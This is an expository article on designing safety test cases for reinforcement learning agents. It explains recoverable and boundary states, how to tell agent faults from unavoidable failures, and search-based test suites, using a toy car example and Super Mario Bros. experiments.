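# Designing test cases for safety evaluation of reinforcement learning agents

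## What a safety test of a trained agent consists of

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, usually a simulator, and receives a numerical score after each action. Over many attempts, it adjusts its behaviour to increase its total score. Researchers have trained agents this way to play video games, move robot arms and drive cars. An agent with a high total score may still crash occasionally, so testers check its safety separately. One way is to put the trained agent in a chosen state, let it act, and record whether it causes a violation such as a collision. The usefulness of the result depends largely on which state the testers choose.

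### Basic terms

In a simple example, an agent drives a car towards a wall and has to stop before reaching it. The *state* is the situation at one moment, here the distance to the wall and the speed. An *action* is a choice the agent can make at each step, here to brake, coast or accelerate. The *transition probability* T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. On a dry road, braking might always reduce the speed by 1 metre per second, while on ice it might do so with probability 0.7 and otherwise have no effect. The *reward* is the number the agent receives for an action, for instance one point per metre gained and minus 25 for a crash.

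A *policy*, written π, is the function an agent uses to choose an action in each state. The *policy under test* is the one whose safety the tester wants to judge. It is usually a neural network, so its rule is learned in training and can't be read in the program's code. A *trajectory* is the sequence of states, actions and rewards produced as an agent acts. An *episode* is a complete trajectory from a start state to a terminal one, where the car has either stopped or hit the wall. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗrₜ, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

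These definitions follow *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which, like most work in the field, models the environment as a Markov decision process. In such a process, the next state depends only on the current state and action. This assumption makes it possible to start tests from chosen states, because how the car came to be 7 metres from the wall does not affect what happens next. In practice, some agents have a memory and some see only part of the state, so for them the test situation also includes the last few moments before the test.

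### The parts of a test case

The form and meaning of a test case varied across the 18 papers that Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) reviewed in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*. Tests that start from a chosen state nevertheless have five parts in common. The table lists these parts for the car and for the agents that Tappler and colleagues (2022) tested in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*. Those agents play Super Mario Bros., a video game in which the player's character runs through a level full of pits and enemies.

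| Part | Car before a wall | Super Mario Bros. |
|---|---|---|
| Test state, where the policy under test takes over | 7 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second | A point in the level close to a fatal mistake |
| Way of bringing the agent there | Set distance and speed in the simulator | Replay recorded actions from the start of the level |
| Number of steps to run | 10 | 40 |
| Safety rule | Do not touch the wall | Do not lose a life |
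| Verdict | Fail if the car touches the wall within 10 steps, otherwise pass | Fail if the agent loses a life within 40 steps, otherwise pass |

With these numbers for the car, the test is hard, but the agent can still pass it. Suppose each step lasts one second and braking reduces the speed by 1 metre per second before the car moves. A car that brakes at every step then travels 3, 2 and 1 metres, 6 in all, and stops 1 metre from the wall. If it coasts instead, it hits the wall on the second step.

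Bringing the agent to the test state can be difficult. Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gimitest*, a paper describing a software tool for such tests, that most environment interfaces do not let a tester define the starting conditions. The tester can instead replay recorded actions, which only requires being able to start the game and press its buttons. If the replay itself consistently ends in a lost life or a finished level, the agent never takes control and the test case is invalid.

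A run with too few steps can stop before the crash. Tappler and colleagues advise making the run considerably longer than the shortest path from the test state to the next unsafe state, where the agent has already broken the safety rule. A test also has to account for chance. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) defines a test case as a state plus a key that fixes every random draw in the simulator, so that a policy which always takes its most likely action gets the same verdict each time. In the Super Mario Bros. tests, the testers left the randomness in, ran each case 10 times and reported the share of runs that failed.

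A fail verdict records a violation and nothing more. Whether the violation counts as a bug, in the sense that another policy would have done better on safety from the same state, is a further matter, and the procedure that decides it is the test oracle. (Some authors, Betten and colleagues among them, already give that name to the function that turns a trajectory into a pass or a fail.)

### Why normal runs are not enough

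A simpler test starts the agent from its usual starting state and counts the crashes, but this works only for poor agents. A good agent fails so rarely that the count stays at zero for a very long time.

If an agent fails with probability p per episode, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent episodes is (1 − p)ᴺ, and it takes about 3/p episodes to reduce that chance to 5%. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need roughly 330,000 normal episodes, more than the training took, to be 95% sure of seeing at least one fall. In another experiment, they used random sampling to evaluate 50 versions of the humanoid saved at different points in training. Of these, 36 never failed during the evaluation, which therefore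 gave no grounds for choosing among them. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, report the same inverse relation for language models after safety training, where directly measuring a failure rate near one in 100,000 can take hundreds of thousands of sampled runs.

Normal runs also seldom enter the states where a wrong action does harm, and running more episodes would not fix this. If a car's policy starts braking 40 metres from a wall, the car will never be 7 metres from the wall at 4 metres per second in a normal run, so normal runs can't show what it would do there. A patch of ice or a faulty sensor could still put it in that state. Standard training, too, rarely reaches the edge cases that safety tests produce, as He and colleagues note, so the agent has had little practice in these states.

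Starting an agent in a chosen dangerous state tests whether it can cope with danger, but not whether it would have avoided it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, where one example of avoiding danger is not lingering in another driver's blind spot. Such a test also can't give a crash rate, which depends partly on how often the dangerous state arises in normal driving. Liu and colleagues warn against testing only rare edge cases, citing a finding that over 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behaviour beforehand. This is a fair objection to relying on exotic scenarios, but a weaker one to choosing states by how much the next action matters, because even on an ordinary road on a clear day there are moments when only braking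 will prevent a crash.

### The training reward and the safety rule

The reward used to train an agent usually combines several goals. In the Super Mario Bros. experiments, the agent gained up to 5 points per step for moving right, lost points for time spent, and lost 25 for dying. The driving agent of Uesato and colleagues earned reward for forward progress without crashing, while the testers separately defined failure as any collision with a wall. A safety rule of that kind doesn't measure progress, so a car that never moves passes every safety test. A fast car that crashes once in a thousand trips may also collect more reward than a slow one that never crashes.

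Discounting makes a penalty count for less the further ahead it lies. Tappler and colleagues trained their Super Mario Bros. agents with a discount factor of 0.9, so a penalty of 25 points twenty steps ahead counted for about 3 points, less than the best reward for a single step to the right. Making the penalty larger relative to the reward may not make an agent safer. They also trained agents on a sparser reward, which kept the deduction of 25 but gave fewer points for progress, and expected safer play. In all but one of the comparisons after 20,000 training episodes, these agents failed more often than the original ones. They suggest that the sparser reward may have trained worse agents, so the result does not show what a larger penalty does when training goes well.

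Testers compare total rewards to find out how good an agent is at its task. He and colleagues distinguish this optimality testing from safety testing, which ignores the reward and checks only whether the agent broke the rule. The pattern of passes and fails gives evidence of the *learned safety objective*, meaning what the agent's behaviour shows it to be avoiding. This may differ from the rule its designers had in mind. Gross and colleagues give the example of a spaceship agent that hits the ground at high speed because its reward put too much weight on landing fast.

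### Two kinds of trajectory

"The states the policy visits" is ambiguous in this field because two different policies may be involved. A *reference trajectory* is a sequence of states and actions that completes the task without a violation. It comes from a search program or a human demonstration rather than from the policy under test. States that the policy under test visits from its normal starting states are *on-policy*, and all other reachable states are *off-policy*.

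A reference trajectory can differ greatly from the path the tested policy would take. A reference trajectory for the car might hold 4 metres per second until 7 metres from the wall and then brake hard, while the policy under test slows down from 40 metres out. The state at 7 metres is then on the reference trajectory but off-policy. In the Super Mario Bros. tests, the search used only two moves, fast running and jumping to the right, although some of the agents under test had more moves and could take routes that the search did not cover.

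A test run follows the reference trajectory up to the test state. From there, the policy under test chooses the actions, and its first action may already leave the reference trajectory. Requiring test states to lie on the reference trajectory therefore restricts where the agent takes over, but not where it goes afterwards.

### Boundary testing and the question of 2022

That rule departs from an old habit of software testers, described in ISTQB's *Certified Tester Foundation Level* (2024), the entry-level syllabus of the International Software Testing Qualifications Board. The tester first divides the possible inputs into equivalence partitions, groups that the program should treat alike, and covers every partition, including those that hold invalid inputs. Where the inputs have an order, the tester then tries the smallest and largest values of each partition and the values next to them,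 because programmers tend to put boundaries in slightly the wrong place. Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt (2026) give the same reason in *Understanding on the Edge*, writing that faults cluster at the extremes of the input.

Hamburg and Roman (2025), in *Boundary Value Analysis According to the ISTQB® Foundation Level Syllabus*, use the example of a login name that must have between 6 and 15 characters. The tester tries lengths 5 and 6 at the lower boundary and 15 and 16 at the upper one. For the lower boundary, they list ten faulty versions of the program's comparison, such as "less than 5" instead of "less than 6". Lengths 5 and 6 expose eight of the ten, and adding lengths 4 and 7 exposes the other two. The invalid lengths account for half of these detections. They can reveal faults because the program has a correct response to an invalid name, which is to reject it.

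Applied to the car at 4 metres per second, the same recipe would pick distances of 7 and 6 metres. The car can stop from 7 metres, but from 6 it touches the wall even if it brakes at every step. *Automated Black-Box Boundary Value Detection* (Dobslaw, Feldt and de Oliveira Neto, 2022) searches for boundaries by looking for inputs that are close together and give outputs that are far apart, and this pair fits that description. However, the state at 6 metres is unrecoverable, meaning that every policy ends in a violation, so nothing the agent does there corresponds to rejecting the short login name.

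Tappler and colleagues noted that an agent in an unrecoverable state "has no other choice than to violate safety", so its failure there gives no insight into the safety objective it has learned. They therefore looked for boundary states, from which a wrong action can lead into an unrecoverable state, and tested the agent there and a few steps earlier or later. All the test states came from the reference trajectory, which went on to complete the task, so each had at least one safe path forward.

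Taking test cases only from the reference trajectory is open to dispute, because states outside it can also be solvable. Betten and colleagues agree that an unsolvable test case gives no information about a policy, but they accept any state from which at least one of several trained policies passes. A single trajectory also covers only a small part of the states that an agent can reach, and the policy under test may have its worst faults in the others.

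## Which failures count against the agent

When an agent crashes in a test, either it made a poor decision or the tester put it in a state where no decision could have helped. *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) gives two examples of such states: traffic that leaves a driver no way to avoid a collision, and a two-legged robot that has tipped too far to keep its balance. Many earlier testing methods searched for any run that ended in a violation and attributed the violation to the policy. *Debugging a Policy* (Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues, 2022) points out that this makes sense only where a good policy could always have prevented the violation.

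### Best achievable safety

To judge a failure, the tester needs to know how well the best possible policy would have done from the same state. The *best achievable safety* of a state s, written B(s), is the highest probability of avoiding every unsafe state that any policy can achieve when it starts from s. In an unsafe state, such as a collision, B(s) is 0. In every other state,

B(s) = maxₐ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · B(s′)

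where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. For each action, the formula averages the best achievable safety of the next states, weighted by how likely they are, and B(s) is the largest of these averages. For a test of n steps, the calculation starts by giving every state that is not unsafe the value 1, and then applies the formula n times. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, begin their testing procedure by computing this number for every state, either over n steps or without a limit, and call it the optimistic estimate.

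An ordinary value function can represent the same information. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) uses a reward of −1 for reaching a bad final outcome and 0 for everything else. The best value any course of treatment can achieve from a state is then the negative of the lowest possible probability of a bad outcome. Adding 1 to this value gives B(s), and the state is a dead end when the value is exactly −1.

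A state is *recoverable* if B(s) is 1, *unrecoverable* if it is 0, and *partly recoverable* if it is in between. Other authors write "irrecoverable", "dead-end" or "bad" for unrecoverable states, and *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) uses "viable" for a state from which some policy stays safe forever. Here "unsafe" always refers to the collision itself, as it does in some papers. Schmalz and Jain (2026), in *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, instead apply it to every state from which no policy can guarantee avoiding a collision.

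### A car with 44 states

In a small version of the car example from the first section, every state can be checked by hand. The distance to the wall is a whole number from 0 to 10 and the speed is a whole number from 0 to 3, which gives 44 states, written (distance, speed). At each step the agent accelerates, coasts or brakes, changing the speed by +1, 0 or −1 within those limits, and the distance then falls by the new speed. At distance 0 the car is just short of the wall, so it crashes only when the distance drops below 0. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar benchmark problem, in which a truck changes speed by one unit at a time and must not drive past the end of a line.

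A car at speed v that brakes at every step travels (v − 1) + (v − 2) + … + 0 = v(v − 1)/2 before it stops. No policy stops in a shorter distance, so a state is recoverable exactly when its distance is at least v(v − 1)/2. This minimum is 3 at speed 3, 1 at speed 2, and 0 at lower speeds. The four states (0,2), (0,3), (1,3) and (2,3) are therefore unrecoverable. Nothing in this model is random, so the other 40 states are fully recoverable.

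A *boundary state* is a recoverable state in which at least one action can lead to an unrecoverable or unsafe state. For the car, the riskiest action is always to accelerate. Accelerating to a new speed w immediately takes the car w metres forward, and stopping then takes another w(w − 1)/2 metres, so accelerating is safe only if the distance is at least w(w + 1)/2. A recoverable state with a shorter distance is a boundary state.

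| Speed | Unrecoverable distances | Boundary distances | Distances where every action is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 | 1 to 10 |
| 1 | none | 0 to 2 | 3 to 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
| 3 | 0 to 2 | 3 to 5 | 6 to 10 |
| Number of states | 4 | 12 | 28 |

A boundary state can look harmless. In (0,0) the car is standing still, and the state is on the boundary only because the agent could drive into the wall. Boundary states also differ in how many safe actions they allow. In (5,2) the agent can brake or coast, but in (3,3) it must brake at once and keep braking. Braking is the only safe action in 6 of the 12 boundary states.

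### Where papers draw the line when chance plays a part

On a dry road, it is certain whether a given policy will stop the car. In the icy version, braking reduces the speed with probability 0.7 and otherwise has no effect, while the other two actions work as before. A car in (3,3) must then brake successfully three times in a row, so its best achievable safety is 0.7³, or about 0.34. Even in (10,1), no policy can guarantee to stop the car, because the brakes could fail eleven times in a row, though the chance of that is less than two in a million.

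Papers classify states like these differently. Tappler and colleagues, in *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, call a state bad only if every policy reaches an unsafe state from it with probability 1, the definition of unrecoverable used here. Jain and colleagues call a state safe only if some policy avoids the violation whatever happens. Pranger and colleagues let the user set a threshold, such as a 0.9 probability of staying safe. A state fails if even the best policy can't meet that threshold from there. The table shows how many of the car's 44 states each rule would exclude as too dangerous for a fair test.

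| A state is excluded if | Dry road | Ice |
|---|---|---|
| every policy crashes with probability 1 (Tappler and colleagues) | 4 | 4 |
| no policy stays safe with probability 0.9 or more (a threshold as in Pranger and colleagues) | 4 | 15 |
| no policy is certain to avoid a crash (Jain and colleagues) | 4 | 33 |

The three rules give the same results on the dry road but different results on ice, where the strictest rule excludes every state in which the car is moving.

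Jain and colleagues have a reason for being this strict. Their models list the possible outcomes of an action without giving probabilities, so they plan for the worst case. Schmalz and Jain give the rule in its simplest form. Every failure state has the value V = 1, and elsewhere

V(s) = minₐ maxₛ′ V(s′)

The agent picks the action that minimises the value, and an imaginary opponent then picks the worst outcome that this action allows. A state is safe if V(s) is 0. In a model with finitely many states, V(s) is 0 exactly where B(s) is 1, because any possible crash has a positive probability. Both approaches therefore classify the same states as recoverable. They differ only on partly recoverable states, which Jain and colleagues group with the hopeless states and Tappler and colleagues group with the testable ones.

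Under Tappler and colleagues' rule, (3,3) on ice is a fair test, although the best possible driver crashes there in 66% of runs, so a tester who only counts crashes will blame an agent for bad luck. Jain and colleagues' rule avoids this, but it also doesn't count the crashes of an agent that coasts in (3,3) and so hits the wall every time. In an environment with a lot of real randomness, their rule may leave hardly any states to test. It suits systems for which a tester can demand a guarantee. For other systems, it seems better to keep the partly recoverable states and compare the agent's failure rate with the lowest achievable rate.

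A threshold is a practical compromise, but not every failure state it identifies counts against the agent. The procedure of Pranger and colleagues fixes more and more of the tested agent's actions in the model as it runs, so the optimistic estimate falls. It lists a state as a failure state once the estimate is below the threshold. States that were below the threshold from the start don't count against the agent, and they can be identified by comparing the first estimate with the last.

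Research on shielding, where a trusted backup controller takes over from a learned policy in dangerous situations, uses "recoverable" in a narrower sense. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) defines a state as ε-recoverable if, with probability at least 1 − ε, the learned policy takes one action and the backup controller then returns the system to a known safe region within N steps, all without a violation. This definition depends on the particular backup controller. A better controller might succeed where that one fails, so a state that is not recoverable in this sense may well be a fair test.

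### The information in a pass or a fail

A test result is evidence about an agent only if different agents would be likely to get different results. Suppose a tester knows that an agent is either careful, failing 5% of tests in boundary states, or careless, failing 40% of them, and considers both equally likely. If the agent fails one test, the probability that it is careless rises to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.05), or 89%, and a second, independent failure would raise it to 98%. If the agent passes the first test, the probability falls to 0.60/(0.60 + 0.95), or 39%.

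In an unrecoverable state, a careful agent is as certain to fail as a careless one. The same calculation gives 1/(1 + 1), so the probability that the agent is careless stays at 50%, even after a hundred more such failures. Tappler and colleagues exclude unrecoverable states for this reason.

If the tester knows which states are unrecoverable, testing there only wastes time. Otherwise, these tests also weaken the evidence from the others. Suppose a quarter of the tests start in unrecoverable states and the rest in boundary states. The careful agent then fails 29% of all tests and the careless one 55%. A single failure raises the probability that the agent is careless to 66%, compared with 89% when every test starts in a boundary state.

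The opposite mistake is to choose a state where no policy could fail within the length of the test. From (10,0), even a car that accelerates at every step doesn't hit the wall until the fifth step. Every agent passes a four-step test there, so the probability again stays at 50%.

Pranger and colleagues compute a pessimistic estimate alongside the optimistic one: the lowest probability of staying safe that any policy can have from a state. If the two estimates are equal for the length of the test, all policies have the same chance of failing and the result can't distinguish between them. Requiring the estimates to differ avoids both mistakes. It also excludes states where only chance determines the outcome, such as when a rock has a 50% chance of hitting the car whatever the driver does.

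Testers of language-model agents apply a similar rule. *ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) generates computer tasks automatically and accepts a task only if a reference solution passes and doing nothing fails. The first condition shows that the task is solvable, and the second shows that the checker doesn't accept everything. A safety test needs a different second condition, because doing nothing is often safe. The tester would instead look for a sequence of actions that breaks the safety rule within the time allowed.

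Unsolvable tasks also harm training. According to *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026), which concerns artificial websites for training web agents, an agent that fails an impossible task receives misleading negative feedback. The first check on a failure is therefore whether any sequence of actions within a set length completes the task. If none does, the failure is recorded as an invalid environment. These cases made up a large share of failures on the unchecked websites and became rare after verification.

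In partly recoverable states, a pass can be more informative about the agent than a failure. At (3,3) on ice, for example, an agent that brakes at every step fails 66% of the time, while one that coasts always fails. If the two are equally likely before the test, a failure raises the probability that the agent coasts only from 50% to 60%, but a pass rules out coasting.

One qualification to the claim that unrecoverable states carry no information concerns time. Every policy eventually fails from such a state, but a short test may end before that happens. If each step carried a 10% risk of a crash whatever the agent did, a crash would be certain in the long run, yet 35% of ten-step tests would end in a pass. These passes would be due to luck, so the tester would again learn nothing about the agent from them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) excludes such cases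 by assuming that a violation must follow any unrecoverable state within a fixed number of steps. For the car on a dry road, that number is 2.

The argument also holds only when the verdict is pass or fail. In state (2,3), an agent that brakes twice hits the wall at speed 1, whereas one that accelerates hits it at speed 3. Recording the impact speed would show which agent limits the damage. This matters for real cars and is a good reason to run some tests in hopeless states, provided that the tester measures severity and keeps these results separate from the failure count.

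### Bugs and faults

Steinmetz and colleagues proposed calling a state a *bug* if the policy under test scores worse there than some other policy would, on a measure of success the tester chooses. Even (2,3) could be a bug if the measure is impact speed, but it can't be one if the measure is a simple safety rule.

Jain and colleagues apply this to worst-case safety. They call a state a bug if some policy is certain to stay safe starting from it but the policy under test might not. Eniser and colleagues instead compare probabilities, and call a state a bug if the tested policy's probability of failing from it is higher than the lowest that any policy can achieve, which is 1 − B(s). For the car on a dry road, the same states are bugs under both definitions.

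An agent might brake when the distance is 4 or less and accelerate otherwise. From the normal start (10,0), it passes through (9,1), (7,2), (4,3), (2,2) and (1,1), then stops in (1,0). A tester who only watched normal runs would find nothing wrong. But if the car starts in (10,1), already rolling slowly, it passes through (8,2), (5,3), (2,3) and (0,2) and crashes on the fifth step.

If a tester ran this agent from all 44 states, it would crash from 11. Four of these are the unrecoverable states, where any agent would crash. The other seven are bugs: (5,3), (8,3), (5,2), (8,2), (7,1), (10,1) and (8,0). They include (8,0) even though the car is standing still there, with plenty of room. The agent's run from each of the seven either starts at distance 5 with a speed of 2 or 3 or reaches that distance at one of those speeds. The agent still accelerates there, which takes the car to (2,3), where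 it is too late to stop.

A *fault* is the mistake itself, a single decision that takes the agent out of the recoverable states. This agent commits only two, accelerating in (5,3) and in (5,2). Both occur in boundary states, because a fault is only possible where some action leads out of the recoverable states. The other five bugs are not boundary states. Accelerating in (8,0) is safe, and the state is a bug only because of what the agent does two steps later. Jain and colleagues give the example of a car that accelerates towards a wall. Every earlier state of that run in which the car could still have avoided the crash is a bug too, including the one 27 steps before, when it turned a corner.

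Steinmetz and colleagues can count a state as a bug even when the agent's action there is fine, because good individual decisions don't always add up to a good policy. In their example, an agent can reach its goal directly from either of two neighbouring states, and moving to the other state first carries no penalty. Each such move could be part of a successful plan, but an agent that always makes it goes back and forth forever. This problem can't arise when the rule only forbids certain states, because an agent that starts in a recoverable state and never commits a fault stays among the recoverable states, none of which is a crash. Every avoidable crash of the car can therefore be traced to a fault.

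Faults are more useful than bugs for repairing an agent. If the example agent braked in (5,3) and (5,2) and changed nothing else, all seven bugs would disappear. Jain and colleagues also measure how many decisions a repair would have to change by checking whether a safe policy exists that departs from the tested one at most once in any run. One departure is enough for all seven bugs. With constant braking as the backup controller, (5,3) and (5,2) are also the only two of the seven states that are not recoverable in Goodall's narrower sense, because the agent's next action there makes the crash unavoidable.

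A count of bugs can make an agent look worse than it is, because a single fault can make a long series of earlier states count as bugs. Jain and colleagues looked for faults in unsafe runs of neural-network policies on tasks including puzzles, control problems and the truck task. Their most effective method found at least one fault in 86% of the runs, and almost always exactly one. In the remaining runs, the violation may have been unavoidable from the start, or the search may have been inconclusive. When nothing is random, a run can't contain a second fault, because the agent can't recover from the first. A lucky random outcome can return the agent to safety, where it may commit another fault.

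Randomness also makes faults harder to define. Jain and colleagues count a decision as a fault only if it gives up a guarantee of safety. The only fault the example agent commits on ice on its way from (10,0) is therefore its first acceleration, which lowers the best achievable probability of staying safe from 1 to 0.999994. If the car later reaches (5,3), accelerating there lowers that probability from 0.58 to 0, but this doesn't count as a fault because the guarantee is already gone. The definition of Eniser and colleagues works better here. It counts (5,3) on ice as a bug because the agent fails there every time, while the best policy fails in only 42% of runs.

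Comparing an agent's failure rate with the lowest achievable rate requires many runs from each state, and the lowest rate is hard to compute in a large environment. Eniser and colleagues therefore also use a substitute that needs less computation, the *seed-bug*. The tester fixes every random draw in advance, as in the test cases of Betten and colleagues, and a failed run is a seed-bug if another policy would have succeeded with the same draws. This method can count bad luck against the agent. Suppose a rock will fall on the left lane with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the right one, and the agent drives on the right. If the rock falls on the right, the crash is a seed-bug because a driver on the left would have escaped, even though the agent made the best choice available. In the experiments of Eniser and colleagues, most states with seed-bugs were real bugs, but a tester needs runs with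 other draws to confirm one.

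## Building test states from a reference trajectory

A tester can check every state of the small car example by hand, but a video game has too many states for that. In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler and colleagues instead had a search program try to complete a level of Super Mario Bros. The program made fatal mistakes, and the points where it had to go back and choose differently became the test states.

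### How the search works

The program needs a simulator for trying out actions and a way to recognise the goal and the unsafe states, but it doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. It uses *depth-first search*, which follows one path as far as possible before trying another. In each state, it takes the first action on its list and continues from the resulting state. When it reaches an unsafe state, it *backtracks* to the previous state and tries the next action there. When every action in a state has failed, it marks the state as explored and backtracks one state further. It skips states it has already visited, so it can't go in circles. The search ends when it reaches the goal.

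The reference trajectory is the path from the start to the goal that remains when the search ends. A state on this path is a boundary state if the search backtracked to it, because at least one action there led to failure and another led to the goal. A recorded human run could also serve as a reference trajectory, but it contains no backtracking, so it doesn't show which states are boundary states.

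The paper illustrates the search with a small graph of eleven states, s0 to s10, and two actions, a and b. From s0, action a leads to s1. In s1, the search tries a and explores s2, s3, s4 and s5 without finding a way to the goal. It backtracks to s1 and takes b, which leads to s6, and from there a leads to s7. In s7, it tries a, explores s8 and s9 without reaching the goal, backtracks, and takes b, which leads to the goal, s10. The reference trajectory is therefore s0, s1, s6, s7, s10, and the boundary states are s1 and s7. In s6, the first action worked, so the search never tried b, and it is unknown whether b would have been fatal.

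The same search can control the car. Suppose the car starts at (10,0) and must stop at (0,0), and the search always tries accelerating first, then coasting, then braking. The car speeds up through (9,1) and (7,2) to (4,3). Accelerating or coasting there leads to (1,3), where every action ends in a crash, so the search backtracks and tries braking, which leads to (2,2). From (2,2), it reaches the goal through (1,1) and (0,1), after failed attempts in all three states. The search records (4,3), (2,2), (1,1) and (0,1) as boundary states.

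### Repeating actions in a random environment

If an action can have several outcomes, trying it once shows only one of them. The search therefore repeats each action. As with rare failures in normal runs, an outcome with probability p stays unseen in n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For the search to see it with probability at least c, the number of attempts must be at least

rep(c, p) = log(1 − c) / log(1 − p)

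Tappler and colleagues define p as the smallest nonzero transition probability in the environment. For c = 0.9 and p = 0.1, the formula gives 21.9, so the search tries each action 22 times in each state. If p were 0.01, the search would need 230 tries per action in each state. The tester also has to know or guess p, which is difficult when the environment is a black box.

The paper describes the formula as ensuring that the search observes all possible states with probability at least c, but it guarantees that probability only for each outcome separately. With 22 attempts, the search misses an outcome of probability 0.1 about 10% of the time. If there are ten such outcomes in different places, the probability of seeing all of them is only 35%. Raising this to 90% would take 44 attempts per action.

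Repetition can also make a path look safer than it is. With repeated attempts on the icy road, the brakes would soon work at least once in every state, so the search could find the same trajectory as on the dry road. But even the best policy avoids a crash from (4,3) on ice only 45% of the time. In a random environment, a reference trajectory therefore proves that success is possible from each of its states, but not that a good agent would reliably succeed.

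### Three test suites

A test case in this method is a list of actions to replay before the policy under test takes over. Let m be the number of recorded boundary states, dᵢ the number of actions that lead to the i-th one, and ref[n] the first n actions of the reference trajectory. The *simple boundary suite* contains one test for each boundary state:

ST = { ref[dᵢ] : 1 ≤ i ≤ m }

The agent takes over exactly where a wrong action can be fatal, so these tests show whether it can escape from the situation.

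The *interval suite* moves the point of takeover along the trajectory by up to w steps in either direction:

IT(w) = { ref[dᵢ + j] : 1 ≤ i ≤ m, −w ≤ j ≤ w }

Varying the point at which the agent takes over from the reference trajectory corresponds to testing values next to the boundary in ordinary software. An agent that takes over early must handle both the approach to the danger and the danger itself, while one that takes over late must complete an escape that the reference trajectory has already begun, for example from the middle of a jump over a pit.

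The *action-coverage suite* replaces the last k actions before each boundary state with every possible sequence of k actions:

AC(k) = { ref[dᵢ − k] · c : 1 ≤ i ≤ m, c ∈ Aᵏ }

Here A is the set of actions, and the dot means that the sequence c follows the replayed actions. The idea comes from combinatorial testing, in which testers try combinations of input values because some faults appear only when certain values occur together. This suite is meant to show which combinations of actions near a boundary state lead to unsafe behaviour. It contains m·|A|ᵏ tests, so it grows quickly with k.

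The table shows how much the suites' results can differ in the car example. The agent is the one from the last section, which brakes when the distance is 4 or less and accelerates otherwise.

| Suite | States where the agent takes over | Tests run | Failures | Avoidable failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | (4,3), (2,2), (1,1), (0,1) | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Interval, w = 1 | The same four and (7,2) | 5 | 0 | 0 |
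| Action coverage, k = 1 | The same four, (5,2), (6,1), (1,0), (0,2), and (1,3) twice | 10 | 4 | 1 |

The simple and interval suites miss all seven of this agent's bugs because the reference trajectory happens to follow almost the same route as the agent's normal, mistake-free run. The action-coverage suite finds a bug. Coasting instead of accelerating in (7,2) takes the car to (5,2), where the agent accelerates and can no longer stop.

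The other three failures in that suite start from unrecoverable states, so they don't count against the agent. The interval suite avoids such states by staying on the reference trajectory, but the action-coverage suite leaves the trajectory whenever a replacement action leads to a new state. The check for invalid tests removes only tests in which the replay itself ends the episode. For the car, it removes two of the twelve action-coverage tests because the car crashes before the agent takes over. A tester has to check whether each remaining failure was avoidable before counting it against the agent.

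### The Super Mario Bros. experiment

The agents in the first demonstration of the method were double deep Q-networks, neural networks that estimate the future reward of each action. Their input was the last four frames of the game as small grey images, because a single frame doesn't show whether Mario is rising or falling. The agents differed in the actions they could take:

- The 2-moves agent could run fast to the right and jump to the right.
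- The basic agent could also run slowly to the right or left.
- The right-complex agent had the basic actions except running left, and could also press up and down. This was the largest set.

The team trained each agent for 80,000 episodes, twice the number suggested by the tutorial they based it on. Each agent improved little in the second half of training. The testers then ran each test case 10 times for 40 steps.

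Every suite found safety violations in every agent. In the simple suite, the right-complex agent failed about 38% of the time and the 2-moves agent 10%. The right-complex agent failed least often at the early boundary states, which agents explore most in training. The interval suite found violations that the simple suite missed, for instance around the third and fourth boundary states.

With only 10 runs per test, some of the differences between suites are due to chance. An agent trained with the sparser reward failed some runs at the eleventh boundary state in the simple suite but none in the interval suite, although both suites include the same test. A test that fails 10% of the time still has a 35% chance of passing ten runs in a row, so a few extra failures at one boundary state are weak evidence that one suite is better than another.

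Agents trained on the second level did much worse. That level has more boundary states, and at several of them even the 2-moves agent, again the safest, failed almost every time. For the right-complex agent, the action-coverage suite with k = 2 was so large that the run did not finish before the team submitted the paper.

The 2-moves agent may have had an advantage in both levels because the search used only its two actions. The test states therefore lay on routes that this agent could have taken itself, and they may have been less familiar to the other agents. The team instead attributes the difference to training, arguing that an agent with fewer actions has less to learn. Both explanations may be partly right, and the experiment does not separate them. A second search with the right-complex actions would help by producing test states that favour the 2-moves agent less.

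After 20,000 training episodes, the safest agent was the basic one, which also earned the least reward. After 80,000, the safest was the 2-moves agent, which earned the most. Across all agents, test suites and four stages of training, failure frequency and average reward had a correlation of −0.7, so agents with a high reward usually failed less often. A linear relationship with reward therefore accounts for about half of the variation in failures (0.7² = 0.49). Some of this relationship is automatic, since losing a life lowers the reward and ends the episode. Total reward is still a poor substitute for a safety test, because it leaves the other half of the variation unexplained.

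### The cost of the search and the states it misses

Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, object that the search can require a lot of computation when the task is difficult, and that it may not find any boundary states. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) makes similar criticisms and adds that the amount of computation depends heavily on the number of actions, and that one trajectory may not lead to every kind of danger.

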